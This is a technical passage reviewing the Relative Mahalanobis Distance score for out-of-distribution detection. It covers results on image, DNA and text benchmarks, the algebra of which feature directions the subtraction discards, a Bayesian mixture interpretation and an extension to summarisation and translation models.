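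The DNA experiment used a BERT-style network trained to fill in hidden letters. It learned from unlabelled training and validation sequences, including those from the foreign genera set aside for tuning.

Fitting the class Gaussians uses the labels of the in-distribution data, even before fine-tuning. The softmax baseline is unavailable at that stage because the network has no classification layer for the task.

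| Network and data | MD before | RMD before | MD after | RMD after | Softmax after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 67.19% | 79.91% | 94.42% | 93.09% | 92.30% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 84.88% | 89.73% | 99.87% | 98.82% | 99.50% |
| BiT, CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 81.37% | 84.60% | 81.37% | 84.60% | 81.04% |
| BiT, CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 86.70% | 89.87% | 94.57% | 94.94% | 85.65% |
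| CLIP, CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 71.40% | 81.83% | – | – | – |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 83.57% | 91.19% | – | – | – |
| BERT, known vs new bacteria | 48.46% | 60.36% | 55.87% | 72.04% | 72.02% |
| BERT, CLINC intents | 75.48% | 91.98% | 97.92% | 97.62% | 96.99% |

Before fine-tuning, RMD outperformed MD in every comparison, by 3.2 to 16.5 percentage points. The largest gain was on CLINC, where AUROC rose from 75.48% to 91.98%. The subtraction ought to help most before fine-tuning, because a network trained on a broad dataset computes many features unrelated to the classes of a particular task, and all of them enter the MD score.

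The pre-trained features did not always give good results in absolute terms. On DNA, RMD reached only 60.36% with them, well below the 68.98% it reached with the small network trained from scratch.

After fine-tuning, RMD no longer consistently outperformed the MD score. For ViT on CIFAR-100, fine-tuning raised the MD score's AUROC by 27 points and RMD's by only 13, which left RMD slightly behind. RMD also did worse than the MD score with ViT on CIFAR-10 and with BERT on CLINC. It kept a clear lead on DNA, at 72.04% against 55.87%, but only matched the softmax baseline there.

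Ren and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning removes features that do not help distinguish classes, leaving little for RMD to cancel. They also considered that pre-training followed by fine-tuning might produce features that model foreground and background without an explicit subtraction. Repeating the axis-by-axis analysis on the fine-tuned transformer would have tested the first idea directly, but they published that analysis only for the Wide ResNet.

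The losses with ViT were 1.3 and 1.1 points, and differences this small can matter near the top of the scale. On CIFAR-10, the share of familiar-foreign image pairs that the score put in the wrong order rose from 0.13% to 1.18%, about ninefold.

Other fine-tuning runs might give a different gap. The tables have one figure per setting and no error bars. Fort and colleagues measured 98.42% for the MD score on the same task with their own ViT-B/16, below the 98.82% that RMD reached here. For CIFAR-100 they measured 95.53%, above both scores in the table. The results are better evidence that RMD brought no benefit with these fine-tuned transformers than of exactly how much it hurt.

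The figures for BiT on CIFAR-100 probably contain an error, most likely from copying. The AUROC of each score, MD and RMD, is identical to two decimals before and after fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning changes the features and raised MD's AUROC by 8 points when CIFAR-10 was the training data.

Fort and colleagues tested a fine-tuned BiT of the same size and measured 81.71% for the MD score and a softmax AUROC of 81.15%, compared with 81.04% here. The figures therefore look right for the fine-tuned network but doubtful for the network before fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues' ranking of BiT as the best pre-trained image network for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 depends on the doubtful figure.

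### Scores in the course of training

Ren and colleagues also claimed that RMD is more robust than the MD score to the choice of hyperparameters, the settings an engineer fixes before or during training. They examined one hyperparameter, the length of training, on the DNA benchmark.

For the small DNA network, the MD score's AUROC peaked early. It was 66.19% after 50,000 training steps, when the network's test accuracy was 82.20%. By step 500,000, it had dropped to 53.10%. The network had by then nearly memorised its training data, with a training accuracy of 99.96% and a test accuracy of 85.71%. RMD's AUROC rose together with accuracy and then levelled off.

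The MD score is the sum of RMD and the background distance. If RMD's detection performance stays steady while the MD score's drops sharply, the background distance must be the cause, either because it becomes noisier or because it becomes smaller for foreign sequences than for familiar ones. Ren and colleagues did not investigate which happened.

The 53.10% in the results table is the MD score after the decline shown in these curves. RMD's final score of 68.98% is 15.9 points higher than that, but only 2.8 points higher than MD's early peak of 66.19%.

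For the BERT-style DNA network, MD reached 77.49% early in fine-tuning, higher than RMD's final 72.04%, but then fell to 55.87%.

Stopping training early has two drawbacks. Fort and colleagues, who report the same 77.49%, used foreign bacteria from the validation set to find the best checkpoint (a saved state of the network during training), and someone building a detector may have no such examples. The early network also had a lower test accuracy than the final one, 83.97% instead of 89.84%.

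An operator could use the early network for detection and the final one for classification, but would then have to run two networks. Because RMD is stable over training, it can be used with the final network alone and requires no out-of-distribution examples.

Even the selected checkpoint was far from a usable detector. When Fort and colleagues set its threshold to catch 95% of the foreign sequences, it also wrongly flagged 68% of the familiar ones.

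In other studies, the MD score did not always peak early in training. With ViT on CIFAR-100, Fort and colleagues reached 93.05% with a network stopped early and 95.53% with one fine-tuned for longer. In *GROOD*, ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues (2023) tracked several detectors, but not RMD, over the last 15 epochs (passes through the data) of training on CIFAR-100. The AUROC of the MD score had a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points on near-OOD images, which is negligible beside the 13-point fall on DNA, and 1.05 points on far-OOD images.

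*Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) compared text classifiers at several points between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps. Longer training made detection worse for every combination of detector and language model except one, which used the plain Mahalanobis distance. Detection declined even though the classifiers showed no sign of overfitting.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared checkpoints on a larger scale. For each training run, they kept the network with the best validation accuracy and the final network. Early stopping improved detection for almost all of the 20 detectors.

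They also measured how closely each detector's AUROC followed the accuracy of the underlying classifier. Wrong training labels weakened this link for every detector except RMD and one based on nearest neighbours. Ren and colleagues had seen RMD's dependence on accuracy in the training curve of one DNA network, and it also appeared across these many image classifiers. This dependence makes RMD's performance more predictable than that of most detectors, but it also means RMD will usually detect poorly when the classifier is poor.

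## Which directions the subtraction keeps and which it discards

Ren and colleagues conjectured that RMD works because the subtraction cancels features shared by familiar and novel inputs. The algebra shows that, with $K$ classes, the score depends on at most $K-1$ directions in feature space, those along which the class means differ. A novel input can lie arbitrarily far from the training data along any other direction and still get the score of a familiar one.

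### Splitting the total covariance

The offset of a training input from the overall mean is the sum of two parts, its offset from its own class mean and the offset of that class mean from the overall mean:

$$z_i-\mu_0=(z_i-\mu_k)+(\mu_k-\mu_0).$$

Multiplying each side by its own transpose and averaging over the training set gives the total covariance $\Sigma_0$ on the left. On the right, the cross terms vanish because the offsets from a class mean add up to zero within the class. This leaves

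$$\Sigma_0=\Sigma+B,\qquad B=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{N_k}{N}(\mu_k-\mu_0)(\mu_k-\mu_0)^\top .$$

$\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance, and $B$ is the between-class covariance, which measures the spread of the class means. $K$ class means span at most $K-1$ directions around their average (two means lie on a line, three in a plane), so the rank $r$ of $B$ is at most $K-1$ and cannot exceed the number of features $D$.

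A change of coordinates diagonalizes both $\Sigma$ and $B$. We first rescale the feature space so that $\Sigma$ becomes the identity matrix, then rotate it so that the axes line up with the eigenvectors of the rescaled $B$. The rotation leaves the identity matrix unchanged and makes $B$ diagonal, with entries $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_D$. Each $\gamma_i$ is the ratio of between-class to within-class variance along axis $i$.

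Let $u$ be the input in these coordinates, measured from the overall mean, and $m_k$ the mean of class $k$. The within-class variance along every axis is 1 and the total variance is $1+\gamma_i$, so the two distances are

$$\mathrm{MD}_k=\sum_{i=1}^{D}(u_i-m_{ki})^2,\qquad \mathrm{MD}_0=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{u_i^2}{1+\gamma_i}.$$

Since $\gamma_i$ is the average of $m_{ki}^2$ over the training inputs, it can be zero only if every class mean is zero along that axis. Both sums then contain the same term $u_i^2$, and it cancels. Only the $r$ axes with $\gamma_i>0$ remain:

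$$\mathrm{RMD}_k=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\left[(u_i-m_{ki})^2-\frac{u_i^2}{1+\gamma_i}\right].$$

These $r$ axes are the class-separating directions, and the other $D-r$ are the common directions.

The cancellation is exact when both Gaussians are fitted to the same training inputs, $\Sigma$ is invertible, and neither covariance matrix is regularised, for instance by adding a constant to its diagonal. Small departures have little effect. For example, if the class covariance is divided by $N-K$ and the background covariance by $N-1$, instead of both by $N$, a common direction contributes $-u_i^2(K-1)/N$ rather than zero. For CIFAR-100, the size of this term is 0.2% of the direction's contribution to the MD score. If the background is fitted to different data, however, the terms are not guaranteed to cancel, even approximately.

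The earlier example of cats and dogs has three features but only two classes, so the subtraction keeps a single direction, proportional to the first feature plus 12 times the second. It discards brightness, as before, but also a combination of the two features that do separate the classes. An input at (12, −1) with average brightness has a first feature typical of a dog and a second feature slightly low for a cat. Its MD score is 20, well beyond any reasonable threshold. But its coordinate along the remaining direction is 12 − 12 = 0, the same as for the cats' mean, so its RMD score is −0.95, the same as an average cat's.

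Parts of this result are standard in classification theory. Linear discriminant analysis, like the MD score, models each class as a Gaussian with a shared covariance. *Bags of Projected Nearest Neighbours* (2025) describes the surviving directions, the eigenvectors of $\Sigma^{-1}B$ with non-zero eigenvalues, as the method's "sufficient subspace". A discriminant classifier can choose a class using these directions alone, so RMD responds only to deviations that could also affect that choice.

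The coordinate formula also appears in speaker recognition. Wang (2020), in *Remarks on Optimal Scores for Speaker Recognition*, derived a score for deciding whether a recording belongs to a claimed speaker, which equals $-\tfrac12\mathrm{RMD}_k$ plus a constant. Wang traced the approach to older systems that compared a model of one speaker with a "universal background model" of speakers in general. Wang's derivation assumes that speakers differ at least slightly along every direction, so no direction cancels, whereas some directions cancel exactly if there are too few classes to span the space.

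### The lowest score lies beyond the class mean

RMD also changes how the surviving directions count. Completing the square in one direction gives

$$(u-m)^2-\frac{u^2}{1+\gamma}=\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\left(u-m\Big(1+\frac1\gamma\Big)\right)^2-\frac{m^2}{\gamma}.$$

The score is lowest, marking an input as most familiar, at $m(1+1/\gamma)$, which is further from the overall mean than the class mean is. Just past the class mean in that direction, the class Gaussian's density barely falls while the background's falls steadily, so the ratio of class density to background density still rises.

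| $\gamma$ | Weight of a squared deviation | Position of the lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.05 m |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 m |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 11 m |

The displacement matters when the classes overlap heavily, but hardly at all for the cats and dogs, where $\gamma$ is 20. With $\gamma=0.1$, measured from the overall mean in within-class standard deviations, a typical class mean is about 0.3 away and the lowest score is about 3.5 away. A foreign input at that point would count as more familiar than an average member of the class.

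One direction can lower the score by at most $m^2/\gamma$, which averages 1 over the training inputs. But if an input is displaced in the right way along hundreds of weakly separating directions, the reductions could together offset clear evidence of novelty in other directions.

According to Wang, the score behaves like the straight-line distance to the class mean where classes are far apart relative to their spread. Where they overlap heavily, it is closer to cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

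### The 2021 simulation and its reverse

Ren and colleagues illustrated their conjecture with simulated features in 1,024 dimensions. Two known classes had means of −1 and +1 in the first dimension, and two novel classes had means of −3 and +3. In the other 1,023 dimensions, known and novel inputs had the same distribution, centred on zero. The standard deviation was 0.25 in every dimension. The training set had 10,000 points from each known class, and the test set had 100 points from each of the four classes.

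The AUROC of the MD score can be predicted by hand. A novel class mean lies 2 units, or eight standard deviations, from the nearest known one, so the novelty adds $8^2=64$ to the score. Random variation across the 1,024 dimensions gives familiar scores a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\times1{,}024}\approx45$ and novel scores a slightly larger one of about 48. Treating both as normal gives an AUROC of about 83%, which matches the 83.13% that Ren and colleagues measured.

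RMD keeps only the first dimension, where $\gamma=1/0.25^2=16$. RMD scores average 0 for familiar inputs and about 56 for novel ones, with a standard deviation of about 15. The two groups do not overlap in practice, and the measured AUROC was 100%. Ren and colleagues found the same contrast using features that a small trained network computed from the simulated data.

"A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection" incorrectly states that the log-likelihood ratio of class to background is nearly zero for novel inputs because neither Gaussian fits them. The ratio averages about −27 for novel inputs and +1.4 for familiar ones. Both densities are low at ±3, but the narrow class Gaussian falls off much faster than the broad background. In the paper's own histogram, familiar inputs have RMD scores around zero and novel ones have clearly positive scores, which agrees with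 this calculation.

MD detects novelty better than RMD when the simulation is reversed. Suppose that foreign inputs look like a known class in the first dimension but are shifted by one standard deviation in each of the other 1,023. The shift adds 1,023 to the MD score, more than twenty times the random variation of familiar scores. The RMD score does not change if the Gaussians are exact, and changes only slightly if they are estimated from 20,000 points. The table adds a third case, a new class halfway between the two known ones. The AUROCs are calculated from the formulas, except those in the first row.

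| Foreign inputs | MD score | RMD score |
|---|---|---|
| At ±3 in the first dimension (Ren and colleagues) | 83% | 100% |
| At 0 in the first dimension | 56% | 99% |
| Shifted by one standard deviation in all other dimensions | above 99.9% | 50% |

The simulation therefore shows the benefit of the subtraction only for novelty placed in the surviving direction.

### How many directions remain

The number of classes sets an upper limit on what RMD can respond to, however many features the network computes.

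| Training data | Classes $K$ | Features $D$ | Directions kept, at most | Directions discarded, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10 | 512 | 9 | 503 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 100 | 640 | 99 | 541 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 2,048 | 999 | 1,049 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 1,000 | 768 | 768 | 0 |

A dataset with a single class has no between-class covariance, so the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian are identical, and RMD is zero for every input.

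The first row has the same numbers as Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers. There, the nine leading axes of the marginal distance were enough to classify the known images but were not needed to detect the house numbers. These axes evidently span nearly the same space as the nine class-separating directions. Most of the evidence for detecting the house numbers was therefore available in directions close to the ones RMD discards.

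In the last row, 1,000 class means can span all 768 dimensions. If they do, RMD discards no directions and only reweights them. Directions that barely separate the classes get weights near zero, while those with large $\gamma$ get weights near one. A shift that RMD would miss with ten classes may therefore raise the score with 1,000, provided the class means differ enough along the direction of the shift. RMD's behavior with 1,000 classes is thus a poor guide to its behavior with five.

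*WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses the same split of feature space but keeps both parts. It rescales the features by the within-class covariance and applies linear discriminant analysis. The detector measures the distance to the nearest class mean in the part that separates the classes. It then adds a multiple of the distance to the overall mean in the remaining part.

For the ResNet-50, the first part contains 1,000 of the 2,048 directions, so the remainder is almost exactly what RMD discards. Using the remainder alone gave an average AUROC of 86.56% on six out-of-distribution image sets, compared with 86.64% for the MD score, which uses all directions, and 87.23% for the combined detector. Of the nine existing detectors in the comparison, which did not include RMD, only the MD score beat the remainder.

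The class-separating part gave a lower FPR95 on two sets of scenes and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, while the remainder did better on textures and on two sets of varied objects. A detector that used only one part would therefore miss some inputs that the other catches. However, the small gain over the MD score suggests that adding up all directions already captured most of the available evidence.

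A direction with very little within-class variance has a large $\gamma$ if the class means differ along it even slightly, and RMD then gives it nearly full weight. Low-variance directions are therefore not always the common ones, though Ren and colleagues equated the two when they treated the first 120 axes of their CIFAR-100 network as the discriminative ones.

Low-variance directions can also contain much of the evidence. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, recomputed detection scores using only the leading or only the trailing axes of the within-class covariance. One vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k got its best FPR95 mainly from the trailing axes. Other networks needed only a few leading axes, and some needed nearly all. Dropping axes by variance is therefore a different operation from RMD's subtraction and can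 remove different evidence.

### Covariances estimated from limited data

The analysis so far assumes the Gaussians are known, but a detector has to estimate them. A covariance matrix fitted to a limited sample captures that sample's accidental patterns. New inputs from the same source do not share those patterns, so they appear further from the mean than the training inputs do.

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, measured this effect on simulated Gaussian data. With $D=2{,}000$ features and $n=5{,}000$ training points, the distances of familiar test points barely overlapped with those of the training points. This matches theory, in which the squared distance averages $D=2{,}000$ for training points but about $nD/(n-D)\approx3{,}300$ for familiar test points. With 20,000 training points, the test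 average falls to about 2,200.

An engineer who sets the threshold on the training inputs would then flag almost every familiar input. Setting it on held-out inputs avoids those false alarms but does not restore the lost precision. Maciejewski and colleagues shifted foreign points by eight standard deviations and found them practically indistinguishable from familiar test points at $n=5{,}000$. They could detect points shifted by 32 standard deviations regardless of the estimation error.

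However, most of the difficulty in the first case comes from the number of dimensions. Even with the true covariance, the MD score would have an AUROC of only about 76% for a shift of eight, and estimation error at $n=5{,}000$ lowers that to about 71%. The loss from estimation error becomes severe when $n$ is close to $D$. With two classes of 1,000 training points each, Maciejewski and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score dropped to about 50%, while a method that compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours stayed above 80%.

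Estimation error affects RMD less than MD, because the identity $\Sigma_0=\Sigma+B$ also holds for the estimated matrices. Errors along the estimated common directions enter both distances equally and cancel. With 2,000 features, 5,000 training points and ten well-separated classes, new familiar inputs score higher than training inputs by an average of about 1,300 under MD and about 16 under RMD. The nine surviving directions are also estimates, though, and noise tilts them away from the true ones.

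This advantage probably explains little of RMD's gain on CIFAR-100. The shared covariance is estimated from 50,000 images, so with 640 features the excess is only about 8, compared with random variation of about 36. The advantage matters more when training data are scarce.

If there are fewer training inputs than features, $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the derivation no longer applies. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) addresses this problem for text classifiers with only a handful of examples per class. A pseudoinverse exists for every matrix, but substituting one may itself harm detection. One remedy the paper discusses is the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, which pulls the sample covariance towards a simpler matrix by an amount chosen to minimise the expected error. *ReMaD* (2026) instead leaves the directions of lowest variance out of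 the inverse, since dividing by a tiny variance magnifies noise.

Applying such a repair separately to the two matrices in RMD breaks the cancellation. Adding the same matrix to both preserves it, because their difference is still $B$. The pytorch-ood library adds a constant of $10^{-6}$ to the background covariance, which noticeably affects only directions whose variance is similarly small.

### RMD as the odds of a known class

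The subtraction can also be derived from a model of how new classes arise. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) starts from a Dirichlet process mixture, a model of clustered data that sets no limit on the number of clusters. Each new input either joins an existing cluster or starts a new one. The probability of joining cluster $k$ is proportional to $N_k\,p(z\mid\mathcal D_k)$, where $N_k$ is the cluster's size and $p(z\mid\mathcal D_k)$ is the density of $z$ given the cluster's members $\mathcal D_k$. The probability of starting a new cluster is proportional to $\alpha\,p(z)$, where $p(z)$ is the density of $z$ averaged over all possible clusters and $\alpha$ is a constant. A larger $\alpha$ makes new clusters more likely.

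Their first proposition is a rearrangement of these probabilities and holds for any such mixture, Gaussian or not. With $\bar N$ for the average cluster size,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{known class})}{P(\text{new class})}=\tilde C(z)-\log\frac{\alpha}{\bar N},\qquad \tilde C(z)=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{N_k}{\bar N}\,\frac{p(z\mid\mathcal D_k)}{p(z)} .$$

The score $\tilde C$ sums the likelihood ratios of class to background, and $\alpha$ affects only the threshold. With $\alpha=\bar N$, a new class is as likely as an average known class before seeing the input. In the cats and dogs example, input A then has about an 86% probability of belonging to a known class, and input B has about 0.8%.

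The second proposition connects $\tilde C$ to RMD for Gaussian clusters with one shared covariance. It assumes clusters of equal size whose means come from a Gaussian prior, and data whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian. For any small $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, if the clusters are large enough and the within-class covariance is small enough relative to $\Sigma_0$, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$

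$$\left|\tilde C(z)-\Big(-\tfrac12\mathrm{RMD}(z)+\tfrac12\log\frac{\det\Sigma_0}{\det\Sigma}\Big)\right|<\delta+\log K .$$

The $\log K$ arises because RMD uses only the best class, while $\tilde C$ sums the evidence for all of them. The sum and the maximum nearly agree when one class dominates, and differ by the full $\log K$ (2.3 for ten classes, 6.9 for 1,000) when all $K$ classes fit equally well. Linderman and colleagues regard this as an advantage of the mixture, since an input that fits several known classes moderately well is more likely to be familiar than its best match alone suggests.

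The condition on the covariance is much stricter than it looks, because it requires the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_0^{-1/2}\Sigma\,\Sigma_0^{-1/2}$ to be close to zero. In the coordinates used above, the eigenvalues are $1/(1+\gamma_i)$, so any common direction has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. The condition therefore fails whenever the number of classes does not exceed the number of features, as with both CIFAR datasets. Even for ImageNet with 768 features, one of the proof's error terms stays below 1 only if the between-class variance is at least 767 times the within-class variance along every direction.

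The correspondence can nevertheless be very close with a different prior covariance. The proposition uses $\Sigma_0$ as the prior covariance of the class means, so the density for a new class has covariance $\Sigma_0+\Sigma$, which counts the within-class spread twice. If the prior covariance is instead $B$, the covariance of the class means, that density has covariance $B+\Sigma=\Sigma_0$ and is exactly the background Gaussian of RMD. Linderman and colleagues used $B$ in their CIFAR experiments, and the AUROCs of the two scores agreed to within 0.01 percentage points.

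The choice of prior also makes the main assumption behind RMD explicit. With $B$ as the prior covariance, the means of new classes vary in the same way as those of the known classes. Every new class must then have the same mean as the known classes along a common direction, so a deviation there is not evidence of novelty. If the prior covariance is $\Sigma_0$ instead, new class means may differ along common directions too, and the mixture score retains half of the squared deviation there.

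Paplhám and colleagues pointed out that an ideal detector needs the density of the foreign inputs. RMD uses the background Gaussian as that density. This may be a reasonable approximation for new object classes in similar photographs when there are many known classes. It is doubtful with only ten, because ten class means differ along at most nine directions and an eleventh would normally add a tenth. There is even less reason to expect the features of house numbers to vary only as those of animals and vehicles do.

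Linderman and colleagues then relaxed a different assumption, that all classes share the same covariance. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, they compared the covariance matrices of all pairs of classes, using the 128 leading principal components. The matrices differed by more than sampling error would produce. Classes with above-average variance in one direction also tended to have above-average variance in most others.

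The hierarchical models estimate a covariance for each class but pull it towards a common one, more strongly when the class has few examples. One version allows full matrices, another allows only a separate variance for each direction, and a third adds a factor that scales all of a class's variances together. In two-dimensional simulations with 20 training points per class, these models beat RMD when the class covariances differed strongly. RMD with a separate covariance for each class worked well only with many more points. On ImageNet, the full-matrix version overfitted, while the two simpler ones slightly improved near-OOD detection.

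Shin and Kim avoid the shortage of data in another way. For each ImageNet class, they choose 16 directions and fit a covariance only within those, where the estimate is stable. They then measure how unusual an input is within the same directions.

Separate covariances also undo the exact cancellation. If a class has half the average within-class variance along a common direction, its own distance contains $2u_i^2$ where the background distance contains $u_i^2$, so a difference of $u_i^2$ remains in the score. The common directions therefore regain some influence on detection and bring back part of the noise that the subtraction was meant to remove.

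## Text generation and language models, with a background from other data

A model that summarises or translates text has no classes, so the original RMD score would be zero for every input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to such models by fitting the background Gaussian to other data, a broad collection of web text.

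A conditional language model generates an output text from an input text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a summariser trained on BBC news sometimes summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

The simplest warning signal is perplexity, which is low when the model assigned high probabilities to the tokens it generated. It worked poorly. Its AUROC for distinguishing CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles was 42.4%, which means that perplexity was usually lower for the out-of-distribution CNN and Daily Mail articles.

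### From many classes to two sources

The models in these experiments have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which generates the output. Each computes a vector for every token. Ren and colleagues averaged the encoder's final vectors into one feature vector for the input, and the decoder's into another for the output. The input score is

$$\mathrm{RMD}_{\text{input}}(z)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)-(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0),$$

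where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ come from the model's own training inputs and $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ from the outside text. For summarisation, they used 10,000 BBC articles and 10,000 documents from C4, a large collection of English web pages. For translation, they used 100,000 examples from the English–French training data and as many from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated sentences from the web.

The output score has the same form, but its in-domain Gaussian comes from the reference outputs in the training data, and its background Gaussian comes from the text the model generates for outside inputs. The background therefore doesn't require human-written summaries of web pages. The generated text may also contain defects caused by the outside inputs, which would sharpen the contrast between the two Gaussians.

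The 2021 version compares an input's fit to a known class with its fit to the training data as a whole. The 2022 version takes its background from other data, so its score measures which of two data sources the input resembles more, and the common directions no longer cancel exactly.

A change of coordinates shows what happens instead. Let $u_i$ be the input's offset from the in-domain mean along axis $i$, in units of the in-domain standard deviation. Let $b_i$ be the offset of the background mean in the same units, and $s_i$ the background variance divided by the in-domain variance. With axes chosen so that both covariances are diagonal,

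$$\mathrm{RMD}_{\text{input}}(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left[u_i^2-\frac{(u_i-b_i)^2}{s_i}\right].$$

A direction's contribution to the score cancels only if $b_i=0$ and $s_i=1$, and two separate sources will almost never meet both conditions exactly. In the original method $s_i$ is never below 1, because the total variance includes the within-class variance, but with outside data it can be. Suppose the two means coincide along some axis and an input lies three in-domain standard deviations from them. If the web text has four times the in-domain variance, the axis contributes 9 − 2.25 = 6.75 to the score. If it has half the in-domain variance, the contribution is 9 − 18 = −9, and inputs farther out along the axis are scored as more familiar. A broad background collection makes this second case less likely but cannot rule it out.

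The outside data also give RMD information that MD lacks, so a gain over MD may come from the subtraction or simply from the thousands of examples of other text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes this version of RMD as a supervised method, alongside detectors trained on examples of outliers.

### Results on summaries and translations

The summariser was PEGASUS, fine-tuned on XSum, a set of BBC articles with short summaries. The near-OOD sets were CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom, which contain news from other publishers; Newsroom covers 38 publications. The far-OOD sets were stories from Reddit and two sets of conversations, ForumSum and SAMSum. The table gives AUROCs, including those of a logistic classifier trained on the same two sources as RMD.

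| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, MD | 65.1% | 79.9% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 99.5% |
| Input, RMD | 82.8% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Input, logistic | 99.7% | 95.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Output, perplexity | 42.4% | 66.5% | 90.9% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Output, MD | 94.4% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 97.3% | 98.5% |
| Output, RMD | 95.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
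| Output, logistic | 98.9% | 98.2% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

RMD beat the MD score in all ten comparisons. The largest gain was 17.7 points, on CNN/DailyMail inputs. On the far-OOD sets, MD already scored 97% or more and RMD came close to perfect separation, so subtracting a background fitted to other data did not reduce far-OOD detection here.

The output scores detected CNN/DailyMail much better than the input scores did. Ren and colleagues suggested that bad summaries, which may be repetitive or irrelevant, look very different from the reference summaries. But this result may depend on details of the set-up. Hofmann and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar figures for perplexity (41.7%) and MD on the inputs (69.0%), but only 62.7% for MD on the outputs. They fitted their Gaussian to generated summaries instead of reference summaries, which may explain the difference. They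 also left out ForumSum because of its retraction.

For translation, Ren and colleagues trained a smaller model on English–French data from WMT15, a translation competition. The table gives AUROCs for the input scores. RMD appears twice, once with ParaCrawl as background and once with C4 split into sentences. The logistic classifier used ParaCrawl.

| Test set | MD | RMD, ParaCrawl | RMD, C4 | Logistic |
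|---|---|---|---|---|
| News 2014 | 53.4% | 79.8% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| News discussions, development set | 67.1% | 86.6% | 91.6% | 90.4% |
| News discussions, test set | 67.0% | 86.3% | 91.1% | 90.4% |
| Law | 51.1% | 38.9% | 26.9% | 48.5% |
| Medical | 70.4% | 84.0% | 81.1% | 81.3% |
| Koran | 73.7% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 96.3% |
| IT | 82.8% | 95.9% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Subtitles | 90.0% | 96.9% | 98.5% | 95.0% |
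| Reddit comments | 66.8% | 94.3% | 95.3% | 96.3% |

RMD gained between 7 and 28 points on eight of the nine sets and lost 12 on law. Ren and colleagues attributed the loss to the vocabulary of the legal texts. Of the distinct words in the law sample, 48.8% also occurred in the in-domain training data, the highest share of any test set and above the 45.4% for held-out in-domain sentences. For sequences of up to four words, law had the second-highest overlap, after the held-out sentences.

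This similarity accounts well for an AUROC near 50%, like MD's. But an AUROC of 38.9% means legal sentences usually scored as more familiar than the held-out sentences. Under the formula above, this can happen if legal text differs from in-domain text in the direction away from web text, or along axes where web text varies less than in-domain text does.

Failing to detect the legal texts may do little harm, because the model translated them better than any other set. Their translations scored 0.781 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality from 0 to 1, compared with 0.674 for the held-out sentences. The 2014 news set also scored higher than the held-out sentences, at 0.731, yet RMD detected it with an AUROC of 79.8%. A detector can correctly identify texts as coming from outside the training distribution even when the model translates them well.

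Ren and colleagues concluded that the method is robust to the choice of background and that both backgrounds rank the test sets the same way. Their results support this only roughly. Changing the background from ParaCrawl to C4 sentences lowered the AUROC on law by another 12 points, raised it on the three news sets by 4 to 5, and moved IT from second to fourth in the ranking. Hofmann and colleagues count the choice of outside data among the main limitations of such methods, since these data determine the boundary between familiar and foreign inputs.

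### A classifier trained on the same two sources

A detector can also learn to tell in-domain text from outside text directly if it has examples of both. Ren and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the same features and used its output, before conversion to a probability, as the OOD score.

RMD is closely related to logistic regression. If both Gaussians had the same covariance, every $s_i$ would be 1 and each term of the sum would reduce to $u_i^2-(u_i-b_i)^2=2b_iu_i-b_i^2$. RMD would then be a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the form of a logistic regression. When the covariances differ, the squared terms remain, so RMD's decision boundary can be curved.

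The simpler classifier was nevertheless better at detecting near-OOD text. It beat RMD on both foreign news sets, for inputs and outputs, and on six of the nine translation sets. On CNN/DailyMail inputs it reached 99.7%, compared with 82.8% for RMD.

RMD was better than the logistic classifier at grading inputs by how much they differed from BBC news. Its scores for other publishers' news mostly lay between those for BBC news and those for Reddit stories and conversations, while the classifier's scores for other publishers' news largely overlapped with its scores for the Reddit stories and conversations. One likely reason is that the classifier only had to learn what separates BBC articles from web pages, and a CNN article may differ from BBC articles in those features as much as a conversation does.

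The grading matters if a system should still answer moderately unfamiliar inputs. On a scale with a maximum of 1, human raters gave the model's summaries an average quality of 0.70 for BBC articles, 0.62 for CNN/DailyMail, 0.45 for Reddit stories and 0.38 for SAMSum conversations. Refusing every article from another publisher would have discarded many acceptable summaries.

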